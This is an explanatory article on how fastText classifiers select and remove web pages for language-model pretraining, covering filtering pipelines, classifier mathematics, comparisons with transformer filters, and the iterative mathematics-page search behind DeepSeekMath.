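# Filtering web text with fastText classifiers: what it selects, what language models learn from it, and whether it can remove dangerous content

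## What is web-text filtering, and where does a classifier come in?

Web-text filtering means choosing which pages from a large web archive to use as training text for a language model. The chosen pages are used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, and is about three quarters of an English word. A pretraining run now uses trillions of tokens, most of which usually come from web pages.

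Most open pretraining datasets draw those pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and lets anyone download the result. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes, and a new crawl is added about once a month. Common Crawl counted 2.2 billion pages in the November 2026 crawl.

Much of this text is unfit to train on as it stands, because a crawl contains menus, cookie warnings, error messages, spam, and duplicate pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, noted that unfiltered or lightly filtered Common Crawl text tends to be worse than curated collections. Developers therefore filter the text before training on it.

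### From crawl to training mix

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every selection method as a function that scores each document and a rule that uses the score to decide whether to keep, drop or repeat it. The function can be as simple as a word count. Developers apply several such methods in sequence. The usual order of work is text extraction, language identification, rule-based cleaning, deduplication, scoring by a classifier and then mixing with text from other sources, though the order of the middle steps often varies.

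*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives full counts for the pipeline behind the Allen Institute for AI's open models of the same name. The pipeline began with 104 Common Crawl releases from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. A program called Resiliparse extracted the readable text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl also distributes ready-made plain text, but *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to choose training data, found that stricter extractors give better results. Extraction left 252.6 billion documents, with pages captured in several different months counted several times.

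| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Result |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion documents |
| Blocklist of web addresses | removes 0.9% of the starting pool |
| Limits on length | removes 40.4% |
| Limits on symbols | removes 22.1% |
| Limits on repetition within a page | removes 12.5% |
| Line rules (lines full of digits, stock phrases) | removes 2.8% |
| English-language filter | removes 2.4% |
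| Sentence rules | removes 3.7%, leaving 38.7 billion documents |
| Removal of exact copies | leaves 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | leaves 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | leaves 9.7 billion |
| Sampling for the training mix | draws on 3.15 billion |

The first four filters together remove 76% of the pool, and the limits on length account for more than half of that. The line rules cut stock phrases such as "items in cart" from a page and drop the page if nothing is left. The line rules, the English filter and the sentence rules bring the total removed to about 85%.

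This pipeline runs language identification almost last because it is slow. The English filter took 14% of the processing time and removed 2.4% of the documents. A page has to pass every test, so the order hardly affects which pages are kept, but running slow tests after fast ones saves time because fewer pages are left to check.

The order can matter more with deduplication. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) removed repeated paragraphs before identifying languages, because many pages in other languages carry English boilerplate. This boilerplate tended to make the language classifier label such pages English or find no clear language. *CuraWeb* (2026) also removes exact copies early, before applying its address blocklist, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

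For Olmo 3, exact copies made up two thirds of what survived the filters. Ettinger and colleagues removed them by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each document and keeping one document per hash. They then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under two site headers, by comparing documents' short runs of tokens. Finally, they cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, which removed another 14% of the text.

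By this point fewer than 4% of the documents remain, and the language detector is the only classifier that has removed any. The rules measure the form of a page, so a fluent advertisement passes them as easily as a fluent explanation of cell division. Albalak and colleagues point out that rules that target content, such as lists of forbidden words, tend to remove legal and medical pages along with pornography. *FLUX* (2026) describes most Common Crawl pipelines as largely alike in their core design, and says that rules alone cannot remove text that is well formed but has little substance, which typically takes a trained model.

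Ettinger and colleagues use two such models, one to sort the pages into 24 topics and one to score them for quality. The quality scores divide each topic into 20 tiers, which makes 480 bins. The developers don't use the topics or scores to remove pages until the mixing stage, when they decide how much to take from each bin. They drop the lowest-scoring 40% of every topic and repeat the best pages up to seven times. Web pages make up 76% of the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, and most of the rest is academic PDFs, computer code and mathematical text. The mix draws on about one in eighty of the documents from text extraction.

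### One classifier, three jobs

The classifier in most of these pipelines is fastText, a linear text classifier that averages learned vectors for a page's words and short phrases and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1. A developer trains it on a positive set, which contains examples of what it should recognise, and a negative set, which is usually a random sample of the web. The higher a new page's score, the more it resembles the positive set rather than the negative set. The developer then keeps or removes the page depending on whether its score is above a chosen threshold.

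The same procedure can serve different purposes, depending on what the positive set contains and whether the developer keeps or discards the pages that score above the threshold. A topic filter uses a positive set of pages about one subject, such as mathematics, and keeps the high-scoring pages. A quality filter also keeps the high-scoring pages, but its positive set consists of text that somebody considers exemplary, and training on the pages it keeps should produce a better general model. A removal filter uses a positive set of pages that the developer wants out of the training data, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, and discards the pages that score above the threshold.

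IBM Research (2025) released several fastText classifiers with its GneissWeb dataset, one for quality and others for science, technology, medicine and education. It trained the quality classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples. It took 190,000 of the positive examples from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text, and 10,000 from web pages with high scores for educational value. Filters that remove content don't have to use fastText. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses fastText to identify languages and a separate detector of sensitive content built on BERT, a neural network that takes far more compute to run on each page.

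Albalak and colleagues treat quality filtering as a special case of topic filtering, with some justification, since both select pages that resemble a reference collection. They also point out that a person can check whether a page is about mathematics without relying on the classifier, whereas "quality" has no such independent standard. The reference collection serves as the example of a good page, so whoever chooses it largely decides what "quality" means.

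A removal filter resembles a topic filter in this respect, but its mistakes have different consequences. A removal filter that misses a page lets dangerous text into the training data, while a mathematics filter that misses a page loses only one page of mathematics among millions. A removal filter can also flag a harmless page and so remove text the model might have needed.

### Measuring a filter

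Precision and recall measure these mistakes separately. Precision is the share of selected pages that are wanted, and recall is the share of wanted pages that the filter selects. For example, a topic filter might score 1,000 web pages, of which 50 are about mathematics. If it selects 60 pages at a threshold of 0.5, and 40 of them are about mathematics, its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. If it selects only 25 pages at a threshold of 0.9, and 24 of them are about mathematics, its precision rises to 96% but its recall falls to 48%.

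This is the normal trade: a stricter threshold usually buys precision with recall. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.73 at the lower threshold and 0.64 at the higher one. Plain accuracy, the share of all pages that the filter judges correctly, would be a poor guide here. A filter that selected nothing at all would be right about 950 pages in 1,000.

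For a removal filter, the "wanted" pages in these definitions are the ones to remove. High recall means little dangerous text gets past the filter, and high precision means the filter removes little harmless text. F1 gives the two equal weight, which may be wrong if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Ettinger and colleagues tested their fastText topic classifier on 20,000 documents and found overall precision and recall of 76% each. Performance varied widely by topic, with an F1 of 0.88 for food and dining and 0.68 for science, mathematics and technology. For adult content, precision was 89% but recall was only 57.5%, so a developer who used that label to remove such pages would leave more than two fifths of them in the data. The classifier was meant to sort pages for mixing, and it may be good enough for that.

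What a high F1 means also depends on the labels used to calculate it. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality filter that reached an F1 of 90.4%. That figure measures how well the filter tells books, Wikipedia and pages from a curated web collection apart from random web pages. It doesn't measure whether a language model learns more from the pages the filter picks.

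Researchers train models on differently filtered text and compare their test scores. Two multiple-choice tests recur in this work, and random guessing scores 25% on both. One of them, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), measures general and academic knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues compared ten finished models, which scored between 70% and 90% on it. Filtering experiments mostly use much smaller models, which can score close to chance on some tests, so a real difference between two datasets may not show. Ettinger and colleagues therefore judge their small models partly by finer measures, such as how well a model predicts the text of a correct answer.

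WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures knowledge that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge, so a removal filter should lower a model's score on it. A model that scores close to 25% shows no sign of that knowledge. A model that knew nothing at all would also score about 25%, so the WMDP score has to be read together with an MMLU score. The filter has worked if the WMDP score falls while the MMLU score stays about the same.

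### How fastText came to this work

FastText was first used in web filtering to detect languages. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, built a detector that recognises 176 languages and ran it line by line over 24 terabytes of text from Common Crawl's May 2017 crawl. Wenzek and colleagues used the same detector, which handles about 1,000 documents a second on a single processor core, and added a quality score. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages and computed every page's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. They then used perplexity to split each language's pages into a head, a middle and a tail of equal size. The head contained well-written and journalistic text. Some of the tail was valid text too, such as blog comments and specialist forums whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's,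 so they decided not to delete the tail.

For GPT-3, OpenAI deleted most of its crawled text, cutting 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly crawls to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. A classifier was central to the cut. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes it as a logistic regression whose positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages gathered by following links. This method is closely related to fastText, although Albalak and colleagues count it as fastText. Selection was partly random, so some low-scoring pages were kept. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, took the same approach with a fastText model that used bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) and kept about 24% of the pages.

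For some years after that, it was unclear whether quality classifiers were worth using. In 2024, Albalak and colleagues still called the question open and noted that three large datasets, MassiveText, RefinedWeb and Dolma, were built without one. *DataComp-LM* changed the practice that same year. It compared quality filters and found that a fastText classifier outperformed methods that needed more compute. The dataset built with that classifier kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages. IBM Research used the same classifier alongside its own in GneissWeb, and the Allen Institute trained the Olmo 3 quality classifier on an extended version of its set of positive examples.

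## How does fastText turn a page into a score?

FastText treats a page as an unordered collection of words and short phrases, each of which counts for or against a label. Joulin, Grave and colleagues proposed it in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) as a baseline for tasks such as sorting product reviews, which neural networks already did well but slowly. On one large set of Amazon reviews, fastText distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for a deep convolutional network. One pass through the training reviews took fastText 10 seconds on a CPU, while the deepest version of the network took 7 hours on a GPU.

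### From words to a score

FastText first splits the text at spaces, tabs and a few similar characters. According to its *Python module* page, any other preparation is up to the user, so "acid", "Acid" and "acid," are three different words unless the user lowercases the text and separates the punctuation. In fastText's *Text classification* tutorial, which sorts cooking questions into 734 subjects, this cleaning shrank the vocabulary from 14,598 words to 9,012 and raised precision from 12.4% to 16.4%. Chinese has no spaces between words, so in *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) split both their English and Chinese text with a language model's tokenizer instead.

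The next step adds n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A single word is an n-gram of length one, and a bigram is an n-gram of length two. "Mix bleach with ammonia" has four words and three bigrams: "mix bleach", "bleach with" and "with ammonia". Bigrams keep a little of the word order that a plain list of words loses.

Every n-gram needs a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The web holds too many different phrases for each to have its own, so fastText uses a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns any phrase to one of a set number of bins. All the phrases in a bin share one vector, even if they are unrelated. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million bins for bigrams and 100 million when they added longer n-grams. The default is now 2 million. Each distinct word in the training data has its own vector, because the lookup table has one row for each of these words and one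 for each bin, as the walkthrough *fastText* (2020) explains. A word that never occurred in training has no row and, with the default settings, adds nothing of its own to the score.

To score a page with N n-grams, the program looks up their vectors a₁ to a_N and averages them:

h = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

An n-gram that occurs three times enters the average three times. A second table, B, has one row for each label. For a filter with a positive and a negative label, call these rows b₊ and b₋. The program multiplies each row by the average, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

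z₊ = b₊ · h and z₋ = b₋ · h

The softmax function then turns the two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The page's score is the probability of the positive label:

score = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

If z₊ is 1.5 and z₋ is −0.5, the score is 0.88. The classifier that DataComp-LM released uses the labels "hq" (high quality) and "cc" (Common Crawl), and its score is the probability of "hq". Its developers set the threshold at a percentile of the scores, so which pages they keep depends only on how the pages rank. Wang and colleagues instead kept every page that scored above 0.5.

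### Training and settings

Training looks for values of A (the lookup table) and B that give the labelled pages a high probability of their true labels. For M training pages, it minimises

loss = −(1/M) × the sum over all pages of log p(true label).

The program takes one page at a time, scores it, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the error, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent. In the two-label case, let y be 1 for a page from the positive set and 0 for a page from the negative set, and let p be the page's current score. The vector of each n-gram on the page then changes as follows:

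a_i ← a_i + η × (y − p) × (b₊ − b₋) / N

Here η is the learning rate, which falls steadily to zero during training. The rows of B receive a matching adjustment. A positive page that scores 0.40 changes the vectors thirty times as much as one of the same length that scores 0.98, because y − p is 0.60 rather than 0.02. An n-gram that is equally common in both sets receives upward and downward adjustments that roughly cancel, while one that occurs mostly in the positive set drifts upwards. According to fastText's *FAQ*, two runs on the same data give slightly different classifiers because several CPU threads make these adjustments at once.

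The developer chooses the settings before training. Wang and colleagues changed most of the defaults in fastText's *List of options*.

| Setting | What it controls | fastText default | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector dimension | how many numbers each vector has | 100 | 256 |
| Maximum n-gram length | the longest run of words that gets a vector | 1 | 3 |
| Epochs | passes through the training pages | 5 | 3 |
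| Minimum count | how often a word must occur to get its own row | 1 | 5 |
| Learning rate | the size of each adjustment | 0.1 | 0.1 |

fastText's default n-gram length is 1, so it uses no phrases unless the developer sets a higher value. Adding bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in the experiments by Joulin and colleagues, and precision by 1.4 points in the cooking tutorial.

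The right number of epochs depends on the size of the training set. The tutorial has only 12,404 training questions, and going from 5 epochs to 25 raised its precision from 16.4% to 50.1%. Wang and colleagues had 600,000 training documents, so their model was adjusted 1.8 million times in three epochs, compared with about 62,000 times in the tutorial's first five. A higher minimum count removes misspellings and other junk, but it also removes rare technical terms, so it may do more harm than good in a filter meant to find specialised material.

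### One contribution per n-gram

Between the lookup and the softmax, fastText only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights. Zolotov and Kung (2017) used this in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* to prove that multiplying each word's vector by B and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then multiplying. Their proof covers single words, but the result also holds for bigrams, because each bigram is just another vector in the average.

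The softmax with two labels depends only on the difference between z₊ and z₋. Each n-gram therefore has a single number that sums up its effect, its contribution:

c_i = (b₊ − b₋) · a_i

The page's score depends on m, the average of these contributions:

m = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5. A positive average gives a higher score and a negative one a lower score.

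A two-label filter therefore needs only one number per n-gram, which makes it a logistic regression on n-gram frequencies. Zolotov and Kung prove more generally that a classifier with k labels needs vectors of no more than k − 1 numbers. Raising the dimension from 100 to 256 may help or hurt training, but it can't make a quality filter express anything new. With the default settings and four bytes per number, the vectors for the 2 million bins take up 800 megabytes. Storing one number per bin would take up only 8 megabytes.

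### How a long page dilutes a short passage

The average matters a great deal when the wanted or unwanted text fills only part of a page. Suppose that a removal filter meets a dangerous passage of 20 n-grams, which is about ten words if the filter counts bigrams, and that each n-gram contributes +4. On its own, the passage has an average of 4 and a score of 0.98. Now suppose that the same passage sits in a page of some 500 words, whose other 980 n-grams are ordinary and contribute −0.5 each:

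m = (20 × 4 + 980 × (−0.5)) / 1,000 = (80 − 490) / 1,000 = −0.41

The page scores 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.5 it stays in the training data, along with its dangerous passage. The page doesn't have to be long, since 160 ordinary n-grams are enough to lower the score to 0.5.

Lowering the threshold does not help much. An ordinary page of this kind scores 0.38 without the passage, so the passage raises the score by only 0.02. Harmless pages surely differ from one another by far more than that, and a threshold low enough to catch this page would remove a great many of them. The score depends on the share of dangerous text, regardless of the page's length. With these contributions, the passage has to make up more than a ninth of the page to push the score above 0.5, and about 60% of it to push the score above 0.9.

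This matters little for a topic or quality filter, because a page that is 2% mathematics is hardly worth retrieving as mathematics, but it is a serious weakness in a removal filter. A developer could score paragraphs or single tokens instead of whole pages, as Grave and colleagues did when they ran their language detector line by line. The passage in the example would then score 0.98 wherever it appeared. But a short passage has few n-grams to average, so one or two of them can decide the score, and the filter would more often flag harmless paragraphs that contain a suspicious term.

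### What an average of n-grams cannot represent

Joulin and colleagues describe n-grams as capturing partial information about local word order, and bigrams capture only the order of adjacent words. Shuffling the 50 sentences of a 1,000-word page changes at most 49 of its roughly 2,000 single words and bigrams, so a bigram filter gives a working set of instructions almost the same score as the same steps in a useless order.

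The classifier also barely registers negation. "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" has eleven n-grams, counting words and bigrams, and seven of them are the complete set for "Mix bleach with ammonia". Only "do", "not", "do not" and "not mix" distinguish the warning from the instruction. Training could give these a negative contribution, but they are just as common in instructions, such as "do not mix the solution until it has cooled". Longer n-grams capture more context, but each is rarer, so the classifier has fewer examples from which to learn its contribution.

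A related limit is that an n-gram contributes the same amount on every page, so "culture" counts equally in a microbiology protocol and a theatre review. Because fastText only adds these contributions together, it can't represent that two terms are harmless apart but worrying together unless they are close enough to fall into one n-gram.

Intent is even harder to detect, because a biosafety manual and a set of instructions for misuse may share most of their vocabulary. If a developer trains a filter with the instructions as the positive set and random web pages as the negative set, the easiest way to separate the two is by subject, so the manual will also score high. Adding safety manuals to the negative set should help somewhat, because phrases typical of warnings would then lower the score, but they would also lower the score of a dangerous protocol that includes safety notes.

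BERT and similar transformer networks compute each word's representation from the words around it, so they can in principle represent all of this. Whether they do depends on the examples they are trained on.

### Transformer classifiers on the same job

*MoganBert-TR* (Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay, 2026) trained both kinds of classifier on the same labels. To build a quality filter for Turkish web text, a language model graded about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. FastText matched the grade on about 54% of the held-out documents, and a Turkish BERT model matched it on 70.7%. Six thousand documents is very little for fastText, which has to learn about each word separately, while the BERT model had already been pretrained on Turkish text.

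*Fasttext vs BERT*, an experiment from Marin, went beyond agreement with labels and compared language models trained on the pages each classifier selected. Marin, a project that develops open language models in public, trained a fastText bigram classifier and a BERT classifier on the same data, with MMLU questions as positive examples and web pages from the DataComp-LM pool as negative ones. It used each classifier to score Common Crawl pages from FineWeb, a large open web dataset, kept the top 10% or the top 20%, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection. It compared the models by bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

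Training on the top 20% by BERT's scores gave the best model. On Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources, it beat the fastText version by about 0.015 bits per byte, which Marin considered significant. Marin concluded that, because it had the computing power to run BERT over Common Crawl, there was "no real reason to use Fasttext models". That is a strong conclusion to draw from four training runs with one unusual set of positive examples. Those were exam questions, which look little like web pages, and a pretrained classifier may well handle that mismatch better. The tools that Marin (2026) published for its August data mix still score quality with a small transformer.

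Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, ran a broader comparison in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. Their fastText filters used bigrams, or runs of four for Chinese. The rival filters used XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer that covers 100 languages, to turn the first 512 tokens of each page into an embedding, a vector that represents their meaning. Some of these filters scored the embedding with a small neural network trained to separate positive from negative examples. Others used the embedding's cosine similarity to that of the nearest positive example, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

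All the filters used the same two collections of examples. One was a curated set of exam questions and human-written or human-checked answers, and the other was a larger set that added machine-generated material. Messmer and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selected pages and ranked the filters on each benchmark.

| Filter | Average rank with the larger collection | Average rank with the curated collection |
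|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and a small network | 4.35 | 6.11 |
| FastText | 7.17 | 8.04 |
| Embeddings and cosine similarity | 8.79 | 8.10 |
| No classifier | 8.72 | 8.72 |

A lower rank is better. The small network clearly ranked best, and fastText still improved on unfiltered text. Cosine similarity used the same embeddings as the small network but did worse than fastText, so a richer representation of the page isn't enough by itself. The ranks don't measure how far apart the resulting models were.

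A dangerous passage halfway down a long page is diluted to a faint signal in fastText's average, but a transformer that processes only the first 512 tokens misses it entirely. To benefit from a transformer on such pages, a developer has to split each page into pieces and run the model on all of them, which takes more compute.

*Luxical* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, cut 600 billion tokens of web text to 60 billion, once with DataComp-LM's fastText classifier and once with the transformer classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. Models of 3 billion parameters trained on the two selections had similar average accuracy and the same MMLU score, 36.4%. But the two classifiers had learned from quite different examples, so better examples for fastText may have made up for a weaker model. The choice of examples can matter more than the type of classifier. *GneissWeb*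 (2025) notes that the DataComp-LM filter, which beat methods that need more compute, had carefully selected examples. Marin and Messmer and colleagues ran cleaner tests by training both types of classifier on the same examples, and both found a transformer-based filter ahead.

### Why cost usually decides

FastText's advantage is speed. The Turkish BERT model scored 96.5 documents a second and fastText about 8,880. The Olmo 3 pipeline had 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication. At those speeds, a single copy of the BERT model would need more than three years to score them, and a single copy of fastText less than 13 days. *Luxical* measured a smaller gap, 19.0 mebibytes of text a second for fastText against 1.6 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but the FineWeb-Edu classifier used a GPU.

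Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. FastText took 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU. They also estimate that training a model of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical filtering experiment, takes about 1,200 H100 hours. A research group that scored all 15 trillion tokens with the larger classifier would therefore use five times as much GPU time on scoring as on training the model, and it would have to score them again for every new version of the classifier.

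The calculation is different for a large developer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the company Reflection that uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.3 million H100 hours, assuming the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token and 40% of an H100's peak speed. To get that many tokens by keeping one in ten, a developer would have to score 238 trillion, which would take about 95,000 hours at the rate given by Wang and colleagues, or 4% of the training time. This rough estimate suggests that Marin's argument holds for anyone training at that scale, at least if they use a small classifier rather than prompting a large language model about every page.

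Developers can also train fastText on the decisions of a slower model. Yılmaz and colleagues ran their BERT model over part of the corpus, collected about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a page, and trained a new fastText classifier on them. It agreed with BERT on 94.4% of a batch of pages that BERT had not seen in training. They describe this as no loss of accuracy, which is generous, since one decision in eighteen changed and BERT's own decisions contain errors. The figure is also not comparable to the earlier 54%, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among six grades. Even so, fastText evidently learned more from 480,000 imperfect labels than it had from 6,000 better ones. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) similarly used a fastText copy of the FineWeb-Edu classifier and reports comparable accuracy.

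Another way to save compute is to run the classifiers in sequence. NVIDIA recommends fastText for very large datasets when computing power is short, and BERT-type classifiers towards the end of a pipeline. In a multi-stage filter, fastText scores every page, and a classifier that needs more compute checks only the pages fastText flags. The second classifier can restore harmless pages that were flagged by mistake. Because it doesn't check the remaining pages, a removal filter needs a low threshold at the first stage. Even then, the filter may miss a passage diluted as in the example above.

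## How are the pages on one topic found in a web crawl?

A topic filter keeps the highest-scoring pages in a crawl. This is difficult mainly because pages on any one subject are rare. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Nemotron-CC-Math* that mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl. Much of the published work nevertheless concerns mathematics, because developers expect mathematical text to improve a model's reasoning.

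### Why a good classifier can make a poor selection

Suppose that a crawl holds a million pages and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are mathematical. A classifier with 95% recall selects 9,500 of those. If it also has a false-positive rate of 2%, it wrongly selects 2% of the other 990,000 pages, which is 19,800. The selection then contains 29,300 pages, of which only 32% are mathematical. In general, let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and q the base rate, meaning the share of all pages that are on the topic:

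precision = r × q / (r × q + f × (1 − q))

On a test set that is half mathematics, the same classifier would have 98% precision and an F1 of 0.96. Its F1 on the crawl is only 0.48 because, although its error rates are the same, the crawl has 99 unrelated pages for every mathematical one. If only one page in a thousand were mathematical, precision would drop below 5%. To reach 90% precision in the million-page example without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%.

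The scores are misleading for the same reason. Developers usually train a topic filter on equal numbers of positive and negative pages, so a score of 0.5 means even odds only where the two kinds of page are equally common. If the scores are accurate for that even mixture, then

odds on the crawl = score / (1 − score) × q / (1 − q)

If 1% of pages in the crawl are mathematical, a page that scores 0.5 has a 1% chance of being mathematical. A page needs a score of 0.99 for a 50% chance and 0.999 for a 91% chance. FastText's scores may not be that accurate near the top of the range, so ranking the pages and working down from the top is safer than relying on a particular score.

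If the developer kept only the top of the ranking, the false-positive rate might fall to 0.1% and the recall to 60%. The selection would then contain 6,000 mathematical pages and 990 others, a precision of 86%. It would miss 4,000 mathematical pages, mostly those least like the examples. To recover them without also bringing back the unrelated pages, the developer needs better examples.

### The first examples

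Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) built *OpenWebMath*, the collection that most later searches for mathematics start from. Their training pages were easy to label because people who write mathematics on the web often type their equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language with distinctive commands such as \frac for a fraction. Paster and colleagues labelled hundreds of thousands of pages by whether they contained any of the 100 most common LaTeX commands. They then deleted all the LaTeX and trained fastText to predict the label from the remaining words. The resulting classifier, MathScore, can recognise a mathematical page even if its equations are missing or unreadable.

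Common Crawl held more than 200 billion HTML documents, too many to process in full, so OpenWebMath began with quick tests. A page passed if its code contained one of the common LaTeX symbols or a string such as "mathjax", the name of a program that displays equations in a browser. A page with neither had to score above 0.8 on MathScore. After extracting the text properly, OpenWebMath applied MathScore again, with a threshold of 0.17 for pages with equations and 0.8 for pages without. The lower threshold makes sense because mathematics is far more common among pages with equations than on the web at large, so these pages need less evidence from their words.

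Paster and colleagues chose to keep a few good pages on other subjects rather than lose relevant ones, because they expected developers to mix the collection with other text. They removed near-copies and pages that a small language model predicted very poorly, and checked the largest sites by hand to exclude poor ones. That left 14.7 billion tokens. About 18% of the documents came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. 12% of the documents fell outside mathematics and the neighbouring sciences, according to a rough machine classification.

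A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on OpenWebMath predicted the text of two benchmarks better than a model of the same design trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile, about twenty times as much text. The benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The OpenWebMath model also answered 5.6% of the easiest MATH algebra questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for the Pile model. On a set of arithmetic problems, however, the Pile model did better, scoring 21.8% to the OpenWebMath model's 16.7%.

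### How DeepSeekMath repeated the search

The Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenWebMath to find about nine times as much mathematical text as that dataset contains. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 500,000 positive pages at random from OpenWebMath and 500,000 negative pages from Common Crawl, and trained fastText on them using phrases of up to three words. They then removed duplicates from Common Crawl, scored the remaining 40 billion pages and kept the highest-scoring ones.

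To choose the cut-off, they trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens, and in the first round they kept the top 40 billion. They based the choice on what a model learned from the pages, so they didn't have to estimate what share of the selected pages were on topic. If those pages were as long as the ones in the final collection, this cut kept about 12 million pages, or three in every 10,000.

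The first round missed many mathematical pages, which Shao and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the positive examples. To find more of these pages, they grouped the whole crawl by site and counted a site as mathematical if the classifier had caught more than 10% of its pages. Within these sites, they marked by hand the addresses that led to mathematics, such as mathoverflow.net/questions. They then added the pages under those addresses that the classifier had missed to the positive examples, and retrained the classifier for the next round.

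Grouping pages by site adds evidence that the words on a single page cannot provide. Suppose the classifier wrongly selects one unrelated page in a thousand. An unrelated site with 10,000 pages would then have about ten false matches, far fewer than the 1,000 it would need to pass the 10% mark. But a classifier makes more mistakes on some sites than on others. It might wrongly select many pages from a site full of sports statistics or engine specifications, which is a good reason to have a person check the addresses.

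Training on the pages recovered in this way also corrects the classifier more than training on pages it already recognises, because these are mathematical pages that it ranks too low. The retrained classifier can then find similar pages on sites that nobody has checked.

The collection grew to 89 billion tokens in the second round and to 120 billion, or 35.5 million pages, in the fourth. Shao and colleagues stopped there because the third round had already found nearly 98% of what the fourth found. They kept fewer than one in a thousand of the pages they had scored. A filter with a false-positive rate of 2% would have selected some 800 million unrelated pages from the same crawl, more than twenty times the number they kept.

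That 98% shows that the search had nearly stopped finding new pages, but it doesn't show that the search had found nearly all the mathematics on the web. A site enters the pool of new examples only if the classifier already catches a tenth of its pages. A site may never qualify if it covers mathematics in a style unlike anything in OpenWebMath, or has only a few mathematical pages among thousands of others. The search may have missed geometry pages in this way. Shao and colleagues report that their finished model could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses in an informal trial, and they suspect bias in their data selection.

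They also removed text that shared ten consecutive words with a question or answer in the benchmarks they planned to use, and applied a similar test to shorter questions. These tests catch copied questions but not reworded ones.

### What the selected pages taught a model

Shao and colleagues then compared their collection with three others. They trained a separate copy of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each collection for 150 billion tokens.

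| Mathematics collection | Size in tokens | GSM8K | MATH | CMATH (in Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| MathPile | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 13.6% | 41.5% |

OpenWebMath's token count is lower here than in its own paper because DeepSeek's tokenizer splits text differently. The gain in Chinese is large because the other collections are mostly English, whereas DeepSeek's search kept both English and Chinese pages.

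The comparison favours the largest collection, since training on 150 billion tokens meant about eleven passes through OpenWebMath but little more than one through DeepSeekMath. Shao and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models after 50 billion tokens, roughly one pass through Proof-Pile-2. The model trained on DeepSeekMath was already ahead of the one trained on Proof-Pile-2, so DeepSeekMath's pages seem to have been better on average as well as more numerous.

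They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new collection. It scored 64.2% on GSM8K and 36.2% on MATH. Google's Minerva, which was 77 times larger and had also trained on mathematical text, had scored 58.8% and 33.6%. Current models score far higher, but these results showed that a public crawl contained enough good mathematics for a small open model to match a very large private one, and that a linear classifier needing little compute could find it.

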